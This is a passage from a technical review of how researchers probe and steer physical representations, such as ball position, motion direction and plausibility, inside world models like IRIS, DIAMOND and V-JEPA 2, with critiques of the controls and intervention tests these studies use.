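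| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

An $R^2$ of 0.85 sounds better than it is. The typical error, as a share of the quantity's standard deviation $\sigma$, is

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{1 - R^2},$$

where RMSE is the root of the mean squared error. For 0.85 this gives 39%. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere across the 160-pixel screen, $\sigma$ would be about 46 pixels and the typical error about 18, or a ninth of the screen. The vertical score of 0.58 leaves 65% of the standard deviation. The paddle's 0.9994 leaves between 2% and 3%.

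The paddle result, which looks like the best in the table, is not evidence of learning, because a linear probe on the raw pixels already gets 0.999. This is presumably because the paddle is a large, solid bar that always moves along the same rows, so a weighted sum of those pixels gives its position. The same goes for the score, which the game prints on the screen. Only the ball result is evidence that training has produced a new encoding, because the pixel probe fails to find the ball.

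A probe on the part of IRIS that compresses each image scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, before the transformer processes the image, and the best transformer layer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the compressor finds objects and the transformer handles change over time. That is plausible, but probes for position in single frames cannot test the claim about the transformer.

An untrained network, whose weights are random, jumbles its input but usually leaves much of the information readable. For Breakout, Anand and colleagues measured an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.51 with an untrained image network, against 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli got an $R^2$ of about 0.20 for a block's position from an untrained network of the kind used in LeWM.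 By contrast, Zhang's untrained control scores about −1.2 on everything, including the paddle, which can be read from raw pixels.

A score of −1.2 is far worse than guessing the mean, which suggests that the probe overfit its training frames. The pixel probe may have overfit too. A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, more than the 8,000 training frames in each fold, so a lightly penalised probe can fit those frames perfectly and still fail on new ones. Tuning the penalty should raise both controls to at least around zero, and possibly well above it. The ball's score of 0.85 would probably still be higher, but the table exaggerates the margin.

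Shuffling the labels checks for a different error, a leak between the training and test data. The researcher pairs each frame with the label of another frame, so there is nothing real to learn and a good score would indicate a leak. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use a variant in which a separate probe predicts shuffled targets from the true physical state. They set this control's error to 100% and report every other error relative to it. Because the control doesn't use a world model, it gives all models the same baseline, but it also cannot show how easily a probe overfits when it has 1,536 inputs instead of five.

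### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same layer

Zhang measures how nonlinear a representation is by the gap between nonlinear and linear probes, $\Delta = R^2_{\text{nonlinear}} - R^2_{\text{linear}}$. For the ball's horizontal position, the gap is 0.06 in IRIS and 0.10 in DIAMOND, and Zhang calls both representations approximately linear. However, each gap compares the two kinds of probe at their own best layers, and in DIAMOND those layers differ.

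DIAMOND is a U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image in four stages to a coarse grid, called the bottleneck, and its decoder enlarges the result in four stages. Skip connections carry activations from each encoder stage to the decoder stage of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. The linear probe's score for the ball is as low as −1.45 in the early encoder, rises to 0.78 at the deepest encoder stage, peaks at 0.81 in the bottleneck and then falls. At one late decoder stage it is −0.27, while a nonlinear probe on the same activations scores 0.91.

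So the ball's position is certainly present. Zhang's explanation is that the skip connections mix it with other information in a nonlinear way. The decoder stage receives a compact summary from the bottleneck and a detailed picture from the encoder, where the active grid cell indicates the ball's position. A linear probe needs one set of weights that works for every mixture of ball, paddle and remaining bricks. A nonlinear probe can first detect the pattern that marks a ball and then locate it, so some of the 0.91 may come from the probe's own computation.

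The explanation is incomplete, because a linear probe on the same decoder stage scores 0.95 on Pong, where the skip connections are identical. Pong's lack of bricks may explain the difference. One could check this by probing the decoder stage's two inputs separately, or by cutting the skip connection and probing again, but Zhang did neither.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect linear codes in physical models. If a network predicts the next state by adding a correction to the current one, its activations must vary with that correction for the predictions to be accurate, and a weighted sum of the activations can then approximate the correction. The approximation gets worse as the dynamics curve more sharply. The pull on a planet, for example, keeps changing direction as the planet orbits. A poor linear score may therefore be due to the physics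 as much as to the network.

Training can also push the linear and nonlinear scores in opposite directions. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* adds a physical target to a model's training, which lowers the linear score for position in a simple navigation task called Two-Room but improves the nonlinear one. A better score of either kind does not guarantee a better controller. In the same task, Maes and colleagues found that LeWM matched or beat an earlier JEPA, PLDM, on every probing measure but planned worse.

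### Ruling out trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these worries into definitions. They use "world model" for a representation of the current state inside any network, so by their usage even a network such as IRIS could fail to contain one. Split the network into two parts, so that $f_1$ computes the activations $z$ from the input $x$, and $f_2$ computes the output $y$ from $z$. Let $g$ be a simple map, usually a linear probe, that reads a simplified state from the activations. The representation is

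- *learned* if no equally simple map reads that state directly from the input;
- *emergent* if no equally simple map reads it from the output;
- *causal* if the state that $g$ reads determines some varying aspect of the output, so that $q(f_2(z)) = \varphi(g(z))$, where $q$ measures that aspect;
- *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, $f_2(z) = \varphi(g(z))$.

Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also recommend a random function as a control when the input and the activations differ greatly in size. The untrained network in Zhang's study serves as this control.

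On Breakout, the paddle and the score fail the test for a learned representation because a linear map can read them from the pixels. The ball passes, to the extent that the pixel control can be trusted, but this result depends on which part of the model is being tested. The transformer in IRIS takes the compressed image as input, and a linear map from that input already scores 0.83 for the ball. If only the transformer is being tested, the ball barely counts as something it learned.

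It is harder to judge whether the ball's position is emergent. IRIS outputs the tokens of the next frame, and a simple map could probably read the position from those tokens about as well as from the compressed input. DIAMOND outputs pixels, from which Zhang's linear probe cannot read the position, so there it technically counts as emergent. But both models are trained to generate the next frame, ball included, so it would be surprising if their activations did not encode where the ball is. Othello-GPT is a stronger case because a list of legal moves does not show the board in any simple way. For a video model, a better test would be a property that no single frame shows, such as an object's velocity or mass.

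Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, but apparently does not rely on it alone. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. It may use shortcuts when the board is nearly full, although editing the board representation still changes its predictions as intended in those positions.

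### Motion, and quantities that disappear in an average

A probe can't read the ball's velocity from a single frame, except by relying on regularities in the data, such as a ball that usually falls at the same speed. orikabeli found that velocity probes on LeWM's single-frame encoder stay close to the untrained baseline at every layer. In the predictor, which receives three frames, the $R^2$ for moving quantities rises by 0.23 at the first layer.

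Giving the probe the latent states of several frames gets round the problem, but the probe can then compute the velocity itself. If $w \cdot z_t$ reads the position, then

$$\hat v_t = \frac{w \cdot z_t - w \cdot z_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

is still a linear probe, and it succeeds even if the model never represents motion. Subtraction also magnifies errors. With steps of 0.02 seconds, independent position errors of one centimetre turn into a velocity error of about 0.7 metres per second, so a model may encode position well and still give a poor reading of velocity, as some models built for control do.

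The raw-pixel control therefore has to use the same window of frames. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens to explain how much such a window can contain. For a system whose state has $n$ dimensions, $2n+1$ successive readings of one suitable measurement are in general enough to reconstruct the state. The state of an unpushed cart and pole has four dimensions (the position, the angle and their rates of change), so nine readings of a single number would be enough. If a probe finds the whole state in a world model that receives nine frames, the data may already have contained it in readable form. DIAMOND takes a stack of several past frames as input, so even its first layer could compute differences between them. Zhang's probes test only positions and the score, and Zhang notes that they may miss structure over time.

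Averaging over space causes a similar problem. A layer of an image network usually has one vector per patch, and IRIS has 16 patches in a 4×4 grid. Researchers often average these vectors to make the probe's input smaller. Suppose the network adds a vector $u$ to whichever patch contains the ball. The average is then the background average plus $u/16$, regardless of the ball's position, so a probe on the average can detect the ball but not locate it. A probe that receives all the patch vectors side by side can easily read the position, because it can give each patch its own weight. Averaging may lose less position information in real networks if they also encode each patch's location in its vector.

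Keeping all the patches can make a probe overfit, because it has many more inputs. A transformer layer in IRIS has 256 numbers per patch, or 4,096 in total. If an early layer of DIAMOND has 64 numbers at each point of a 64×64 grid, it has over 260,000, far more than any probe can fit safely with 10,000 frames. Zhang does not report whether the probes averaged over space or kept every position. In the early layers of DIAMOND, averaging would erase the ball, and keeping every position would risk overfitting. Either could produce some of the negative scores that Zhang attributes to the architecture.

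### Pushing the activations

To find out whether IRIS uses what the probes read, Zhang shifts the activations of one middle layer along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The model then predicts the next frame's tokens, and Zhang measures the change from the old probabilities $p_k$ to the new ones $p'_k$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k / p'_k)$, which is zero when nothing has changed. The divergence rises with the size of the push, $|\alpha|$, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the representations are "functionally used".

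The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because a random direction would probably have given a similar figure. The divergence is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and can't be negative, so for small pushes it grows roughly as $\alpha^2$ in any direction that affects the output. Over evenly spaced values starting from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.97. Zhang reports no results for random directions.

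The size of the effect is more informative than its correlation. At $\alpha = 40$ the divergence is 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.002 means that on average at most about 3% of the probability has moved to different tokens. Replacing the single token that covers the score and part of the bricks produces a divergence above 1 and changes about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball. The difference could also arise because the paddle covers more of the picture, or because the particular direction the ball's probe found has little effect on later layers.

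Most importantly, the test doesn't check how the predicted frame changed. If the researcher increases the ball's horizontal coordinate, the ball should appear further to the right in that frame. But the divergence would be just as large if the ball moved left, vanished or turned into a brick. IRIS can decode its tokens into an image, so the researcher could have checked where the ball appeared.

Probe directions can also be unreliable for editing because the best direction for reading a quantity can be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a layer has two units, one holding the ball's position plus the number of bricks and the other holding only the number of bricks. The best probe for the ball's position subtracts the second unit from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. Moving the activations along $(1, -1)$ raises the ball's reading but also lowers the brick count, while moving them along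 $(1, 0)$ changes only the ball's position. In practice, either kind of direction may work better. In LeWM, orikabeli got cleaner edits from ridge weights than from the difference between average activations.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test on Breakout would begin in the game itself. The researcher moves the real ball ten pixels to the right by writing to the console's memory, leaves everything else alone, and records the next frame. This is the target. She then pushes the model's activations with $\alpha = 10 / \lVert w \rVert$, which raises the probe's reading by exactly ten pixels, decodes the predicted frame and measures where the ball is. She compares the result with four alternatives:

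- no push at all
- random directions of the same length
- the direction for a different object
- the right direction at the wrong moment

The paddle and the bricks should stay where they would be in the real game.

It also helps to check the edit before looking at its consequences. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with a second set of probes, trained on different data from the ones used to make the edit. Completeness $C$ measures how far these probes now report the intended value, and selectivity $S$ how little their readings of other properties have changed. Both run from 0 to 1, and the combined score is the harmonic mean

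$$\frac{2CS}{C + S},$$

which is zero for an edit that does nothing, however selective it may be. Canby and colleagues also choose the data for these probes so that the properties vary independently, since a probe trained on correlated properties might read one from the other. They tested the language model BERT on grammatical number, singular or plural. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and no method was reliable at all layers. Writing in a new value worked far better than trying to erase the old one.

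*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) comes close to the full standard. The simulator contains two discs that move and collide in a box, and the world model has a latent state of 192 numbers. An edit changes one component of one disc's velocity, and the simulator computes the resulting future. Liu and Chen first give the model the edited scene as ordinary input and confirm that it predicts the edited future, because a model that fails this step could not pass any internal test, whatever its activations contained.

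They derive the edit from the model's responses instead of from a probe. For 1,024 training cases, they record how the velocity change alters the latent state, then extract a few directions that account for most of those differences. A linear map then sets how far to move along each direction, given the current physical state and the requested change. At test time, they apply the edit once and let the model run for twelve steps with no further observations.

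One or two directions were too few, but four were enough. This suggests that a shift along a single probe direction may be too narrow even for one velocity component, and the direction of motion in video models seems to need many more. Liu and Chen settled on the procedure before testing it on three newly trained models. They required a success rate of at least 80% in episodes with a collision and, separately, in episodes without one. Two models met both requirements, while the third reached 71% in episodes without a collision. Random edits of equal size did not reach the target in any of the three models, and edits to the wrong object or at the wrong time failed, as they should.

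When a disc's position was edited instead, the edited predictions passed the basic accuracy test in all three models tried, but so did predictions with no edit or a random edit. This may be because the shifts were small enough for the unedited future to fall within the tolerance. Editing the wrong object also gave comparable results. Liu and Chen therefore make no causal claim about position, although without the controls these would have been among the strongest results in the paper.

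The experiment was run under favorable conditions. The model receives positions and velocities as numbers rather than images, it takes no actions, and its training data included edited trajectories. After one step, less than 3% of the edit's effect remains within the four directions, because the model's dynamics spread it through the rest of the latent state. The four directions are therefore a place to intervene on the disc's motion, but most of the mechanism that carries the motion forward lies outside them.

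Working with images and actions raises problems that don't appear in a tidy simulator. orikabeli tried to edit LeWM on Push-T, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and judged each edit with separately trained probes on ten test frames. Adding a ridge direction moved the pusher, but every edit that moved the block moved the pusher nearly as much. In the training data the block moves only when the pusher does, so training did little to encourage the model to encode them separately. A probe could also read the block's position from the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.73, but edits became selective only around the tenth of twelve layers. The layer where a probe first succeeds can therefore be a poor place to intervene. orikabeli proposes retraining on frames that place the pusher and the block independently, which would show whether the data or the editing method caused the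 problem.

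## How video models encode motion and physical plausibility

V-JEPA 2 takes in a short clip at once, so its input shows how things move, unlike a single frame of Breakout. Researchers can therefore look inside the model for a ball's velocity and, more generally, for signs of whether the events in the clip are physically possible. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of both. It concludes that video models do not store motion in compact variables as a physics engine would, but several of its measurements fit a compact variable equally well.

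### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and timing how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model has an encoder $E$ and a predictor $P$, and its surprise is the distance between the representation it predicts for the coming frames and the one it computes when they arrive:

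$$\text{surprise} = \lVert P(E(x_{\text{past}})) - E(x_{\text{future}}) \rVert_1 .$$

The model passes a pair if the impossible video gives the higher surprise. It receives no training on the task.

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other benchmarks where guessing gives 50%. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the past-clip length that gave the highest score for each model and property.

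V-JEPA did best on events that involve a single object. On GRASP, it averaged 98% on tests of whether an unsupported object falls, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on tests of collisions or of whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the model's frame rate.

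VideoMAE-v2, a model that learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, scored barely above an untrained network at detecting impossible events from its prediction errors. Yet Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to detect impossible events from the activations of its largest version, so that network contains information that its prediction errors hardly reveal.

### A jump at one third of the depth

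Joseph and colleagues froze three sizes of V-JEPA 2, along with VideoMAE-v2. They averaged the patch vectors in each layer and trained a linear probe on each layer's averages to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The two versions of a scene differ only from a single frame onwards, so colour and texture don't help to tell them apart. Cross-validation kept related videos in the same fold.

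In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stays near 50% for roughly the first third of the layers, then jumps to between 85% and 95%. It peaks in the middle third and falls towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the region of the jump the Physics Emergence Zone. The zone appears at the same relative depth in all three model sizes, and for vanishing objects, changing shapes and broken paths. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model has a similar jump, but the smaller models show no reliable jump.

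Because of the decline towards the output, features taken from the last layer may lack information about physics that earlier layers contain. When Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and measured its surprise, the middle layers gave the best results.

The jump may not be specific to physics. A probe that detects whether a video's frames are shuffled improves at the same depth, while probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising everyday actions do not. Coherence over time in general could be what becomes readable there, including whether an object continues to exist. However, simple differences between neighbouring frames would not be enough to judge every IntPhys video, because some of the impossible events happen behind a screen.

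### Speed early, direction later

IntPhys has no velocity labels, so Joseph and colleagues rendered their own videos of a single ball seen from above. The 392 clips cover eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasts 16 frames, or two thirds of a second. A second set of 280 clips shows balls accelerating from rest.

Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about one third of the way through the network. This is likely because a faster ball changes more pixels between frames whichever way it moves, and averaging over patches preserves the total change. The input may already contain most of the information the probe needs. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.98 for a rolling ball's speed in the video generator Wan 2.1 when the probe reads the relevant region of the frame, but a probe on the model's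 noisy input already gets about 0.84.

Probes on individual patches also find traces of direction in the early layers, tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24 layers in V-JEPA 2 Large, single patches become sufficient to read direction. From about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame also starts to work on the other half. The jump therefore marks a change of format, from a local signal to one that is available across the frame. Joseph and colleagues found the same pattern for objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, though with much lower scores.

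They also argue that the model does not derive acceleration from velocity, because both become readable at the same depth. The clips cannot show this, because a ball that starts from rest with acceleration $a$ has an average speed of $aT/2$ over a clip of length $T$, so a probe that can read average speed can also read acceleration. Clips in which starting speed and acceleration vary independently would separate the two.

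### A ring of direction-tuned units

Like the pole's angle, a direction jumps from 360 degrees back to zero, so Joseph and colleagues train the probe to predict its cosine and sine, and recover the angle from the pair. They describe each unit in the same terms, fitting its activation $a_i$ to

$$a_i(\theta) = b_i + g_i \cos(\theta - \theta_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the ball's direction, $\theta_i$ is the direction to which the unit responds most strongly, and $g_i$ is the strength of the response.

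If two units prefer 0 and 90 degrees, with $b_i = 0$ and $g_i = 1$, a ball moving at 30 degrees gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees. As the ball's direction turns through 360 degrees, the pair of activations traces a circle. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, most feed-forward units fit a cosine curve well, and their preferred directions cover all 360 degrees. At layer 0 the tuning is disorganised, and speed has no comparable ring at any layer. Joseph and colleagues point out that neurons in the primate visual cortex encode motion direction similarly.

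A pure cosine code for direction has two dimensions however many units take part. For example, a unit that prefers 45 degrees has the activation $0.71\cos\theta + 0.71\sin\theta$, which is a weighted sum of the first two units' activations. Even a thousand cosine-tuned units therefore trace a circle in a flat plane.

### Forty dimensions or two

Joseph and colleagues nevertheless report that direction occupies 40 to 50 dimensions at this depth and up to 80 near the output, while plausibility occupies about 20. To count the dimensions for direction, they train a probe for its cosine and sine, remove the probe's weight directions from all activations, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until a new probe performs close to chance, then count the dimensions removed.

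As more dimensions are removed, the probe's accuracy rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern for direction but not for speed. Joseph and colleagues attribute this to pairs of features, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the direction angle. That would explain the pattern if each round removed one axis of a pair and left the other, but their appendix describes probes that remove both together, so the pattern still needs an explanation. The number of dimensions removed at layer 8 also varied, from 50 in one experiment to 136 in another.

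The same probes supply the directions for steering. To make every ball appear to move at 90 degrees, Joseph and colleagues keep the part of each activation vector outside the probes' subspace and change the part inside it until all the probes read 90 degrees. Steering along one probe leaves an average error of more than 80 degrees, almost no improvement on the 83 degrees without steering. Steering along all of them brings the error below 0.5 degrees.

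The smaller figure is probably so low because the method forces those same probes to output the target. In a stricter version, Joseph and colleagues built the steering from 240 videos and trained a separate probe on 103 others. With 20 steering probes, the separate probe's output was still 11.9 degrees from the target. All of these errors measure only what a probe decodes. One could also test whether V-JEPA 2's predictor continues a steered clip as though the ball were moving at 90 degrees, but this experiment did not.

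The need for so many dimensions may also come from the choice of probe weights as the directions to remove. Let $h$ be the activations and $y = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, both with their means subtracted. A linear probe can only exploit the covariance

$$C = \mathbb E[h\,y^\top],$$

which has just two columns. If a researcher removes those two columns from the activations, no covariance with $y$ is left, and apart from sampling error no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Two dimensions are enough, however the network stores direction. The best probe's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}C$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations with each other, and these point elsewhere when units are correlated.

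In the earlier example, one unit held the ball's position plus the number of bricks, and the other held only the number of bricks. Removing the probe's direction $(1,-1)$ leaves the sum of the two units, from which a second probe can still partly read the ball's position. Removing $(1,0)$ leaves only the number of bricks. Repeatedly removing probe weights therefore measures how redundantly the direction of motion can be read from a layer, but not the size of the variable.

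A similar calculation applies to steering. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_{90}$ be the average activations for balls moving at 0 and at 90 degrees. Adding the single vector $\mu_{90} - \mu_0$ to every 0-degree clip changes the average reading of any linear probe $Wh + b$ to

$$W(\mu_0 + \mu_{90} - \mu_0) + b = W\mu_{90} + b,$$

which is its average reading for real 90-degree clips. One vector is enough for each pair of directions. Joseph and colleagues did try to steer within the plane of the ring and found little effect, but they did so in the feed-forward units, whose output is only one of several contributions to the activations that the probe reads.

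### Does a right angle rule out a shared variable?

Cognitive scientists disagree about how people judge physical events. Some think the mind contains something like a game engine, which uses a few variables such as position and velocity for every task. Others think it relies on separate rules and shortcuts for different situations. Joseph and colleagues argue that video models work in the second way, and they base much of their case on comparing the probes for direction with those for plausibility.

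Joseph and colleagues collect the weights of each kind of probe into a subspace and measure the angles between the motion and plausibility subspaces. At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions and captures 12.9% of the plausibility subspace, while a random subspace of that size would capture 13.3%. From layer 7 to layer 19, the average angles between the direction and plausibility subspaces are about 69 to 75 degrees, and those between speed and plausibility exceed 80 degrees. The researchers infer that the motion and plausibility tasks share no underlying variable.

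The paper's own removal experiment shows that two probes can be perpendicular and still decode the same variable. Each new direction probe uses an axis at right angles to all the earlier ones, yet they all decode the direction of the same ball.

The plausibility and direction probes would also be at right angles if the network computed plausibility from direction. Suppose a ball passes behind a screen. Let $u$ be $+1$ if the ball moves right beforehand and $-1$ if it moves left, and define $v$ the same way for its motion afterwards. The ball can't suddenly reverse, so the clip is impossible when $uv = -1$. Across a balanced set of clips, $uv$ is uncorrelated with both $u$ and $v$. If the network multiplies the two and writes the result to a new axis, the plausibility probe will read that axis and not the ones that encode direction. A hand-coded physics engine that stored velocity in one memory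 cell and an error flag computed from it in another would pass the same test for "separate" representations.

Steering could distinguish the two views. A researcher would change the encoded motion direction in the last few time steps of an ordinary clip, using a steering vector shown to control it, and check whether the plausibility probe classifies the clip as impossible. If it does, plausibility depends on the encoded motion direction despite the angle. If it doesn't, the case for separate codes is much stronger.

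The other arguments against a physics engine are no more decisive. Joseph and colleagues point out that the models favour speed and direction over horizontal and vertical velocity, but these are equivalent coordinates for the same motion. They also note that direction becomes readable from many patches instead of one slot per object. This is evidence against a list of objects, but it doesn't rule out a single direction variable copied across patches. The abstract of the ICML version, published in July under the same title, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, also argues against compact variables and describes the representations as "brain-like".

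### Suppressing local attention

Joseph and colleagues also intervened on the network's computation. Attention heads move information between patches. In the emergence zone, some heads attend to patches that are unusually close in space and time, while others attend to distant ones. In V-JEPA 2 Large, which divides a clip into eight time steps of 14 × 14 patches, the team set attention to nearby patches to zero only in this zone and rescaled the remaining attention weights. They then probed for direction, plausibility and the content of ImageNet photographs.

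| Suppressed attention | Direction, $R^2$ | Plausibility, accuracy | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Suppressing attention within a small neighbourhood of space and time nearly destroys the encoding of direction but barely affects performance on ImageNet. The damage is therefore specific to tasks that involve time, at least until the suppressed region becomes large. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local attention, even though they use separate subspaces. Suppressing the same neighbourhood at other depths would show how specific the effect is to the emergence zone.

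The table also gives better evidence for separate codes than the angles do. Suppression over three time steps reduces plausibility to chance while direction stays mostly readable. The small combined suppression has nearly the opposite effect, reducing direction to 0.14 while plausibility keeps about two fifths of its margin over chance. In that case, the plausibility probe does not rely mainly on the direction that the other probe detects, though direction could still be one of several signals it uses.

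### Steering a simulated fluid

Walrus is a transformer trained on numerical simulations of fluids, gases and chemical reactions. It receives the recent state of a simulated system as fields of numbers, such as pressure and velocity, and predicts the next state. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) used two groups of simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other, one in which vortices form and one in which the two layers flow smoothly. They averaged the activations of the last block before the decoder over each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to the activations of new runs.

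Fear and colleagues used this one direction to create vortices in a smooth flow and remove them from a turbulent one. Other directions, found the same way, made fluids mix more or less and a simulation run faster or slower. The vortex direction also affected unrelated systems. It increased rotation along shock fronts in a gas, and it turned moving spots into spirals in a chemical reaction, where fluid vortices do not exist.

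Calling this difference "one direction" makes it sound simpler than it is, because it has a separate value for each time step, location and channel. It can therefore contain something close to a picture of a vortex in a particular place. Fear and colleagues also tested a version averaged over time and space, which keeps only one value per channel. This version had to be added at greater strength and produced a smaller vortex, but the other fields looked more natural. Subtracting the full version swapped high and low pressure, whereas removing a vortex should have flattened the pressure field. Flows that were further from forming a vortex by themselves also required greater strength, until the fields no longer looked physical. Fear and colleagues judged the results mainly by eye, and a random direction of equal strength would be a useful comparison.

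Joseph and colleagues take the contrast with Walrus to mean that a model's training data and objective determine whether it has compact variables. They may be right, but the two teams also found their directions by different methods. Fear and colleagues subtracted averages, which by construction shifts the average reading of every linear probe, while Joseph and colleagues used probe weights, which don't guarantee that shift. When Liu and Chen derived their edits from a model's responses to changed velocities, four directions were enough to edit one velocity component. The difference can't be attributed to the models themselves until someone applies the same method to both V-JEPA 2 and Walrus.

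The outcomes also differ in kind. Walrus outputs a simulation, so steering the model changed its predictions, and the resulting vortex is visible in the output.

### Steering plausibility in VideoMAE

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single vector can also control how a video encoder represents plausibility. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length one. Alam trained probes on IntPhys at each of the 12 layers of VideoMAE-base, added the vector from layer 5 to the activations, and measured the result with the layer-5 probe. The probe's probability of "impossible" rose to 1 for all test videos with a positive coefficient and fell to 0 with a negative one.

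This had to happen. If the probe has weights $w$ and offset $b$, and $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$, its reading after the push is

$$w\cdot(h + \alpha\hat w) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert,$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ produces any desired answer, whether or not the network ever uses that direction. A probe trained on random labels would be just as easy to steer.

Pushes at layers 6 to 11 changed none of the probe's answers, but they could not have, because the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before those layers. The result therefore does not support Alam's further conclusion that the effect is specific to the emergence zone. Pushes at layers 0 to 4 did carry through to the probe, which shows that a disturbance survives a few layers. A test at the output, or with a separate probe on a later layer, could show whether the later pushes have an effect.

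It is also doubtful that this model has an emergence zone. The probe's accuracy is 70.1% at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, a difference well within the variation between folds. That agrees with Joseph and colleagues, who found no reliable jump in the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models. Removing two or three dimensions reduced the accuracy of Alam's probe to chance, compared with about 20 for plausibility in V-JEPA 2, but a probe that starts at 70% has less accuracy to lose. Alam's plausibility vector is at 90 degrees to the direction for left or right motion and at 85 degrees to a random vector, so by this measure it is slightly closer to the random vector than to the motion direction.

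### Readable layers and influential layers

Video generators offer another comparison, because researchers can see how an intervention changes their output. A generator normally produces activations while making its own videos, so to study real ones, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process backwards in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. They started from a real IntPhys video, followed the model's denoising path back to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. A linear probe on the compressed video that the transformer receives could not distinguish possible from impossible videos, but probes on the transformer's activations could, with 88.9% accuracy in the best block of the generator WAN.

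Esmati and colleagues describe this as consistent with the Physics Emergence Zone, which they also reproduced in V-JEPA 2. But the depth is rather different, as plausibility was most readable at block 22 of WAN's 30, nearly three quarters of the way through. They also report that WAN beats V-JEPA 2 by 81% to 71%, but these figures average over all blocks, so the near-chance results in the first third of V-JEPA 2 lower its score.

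The researchers then added noise to one block at a time while WAN generated videos, and used the probes to measure how implausible they became. Noise in blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, even though plausibility was easiest to read from a block far from these. Some of this difference is expected, because noise in an early block also passes through every later one. Still, the block where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where a video model determines what happens next.

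## Whether a model's internal dynamics follow the physics

A world model can encode a pendulum's current angle and speed correctly and still mispredict its motion over the next second. A probe on the encoder's output cannot reveal this error, because the error is in the transition function. To find it, researchers have to let the model predict many steps ahead and compare its predictions with what the real system does under the same actions.

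### When a latent world model is faithful

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Write $r(s)$ for the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in physical state $s$. Then, for every state and every action,

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).$$

On the left, the model encodes the state and predicts the next step in latent space. On the right, the real system takes the step and the model encodes the outcome. The second condition is that $r$ is injective, so no two physical states share a latent state. With camera images, the encoder needs a short history of images to meet this condition, because one image does not show velocity.

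Take a pendulum that swings with its motor off. Let $\theta$ be its angle from the lowest point in radians and $\omega$ its angular velocity, and suppose the simulator updates them every 0.1 seconds by

$$\theta' = \theta + 0.1\,\omega, \qquad \omega' = \omega - \sin\theta.$$

If the current state is $\theta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 1$, the next state is $\theta' = 0.6$ and $\omega' = 0.52$. Suppose the encoder stores the sum and difference, $z = (\theta + \omega,\ \theta - \omega)$. The latent state is then $(1.5, -0.5)$ before the step and $(1.12, 0.08)$ after it, so a faithful transition function must map the first to the second.

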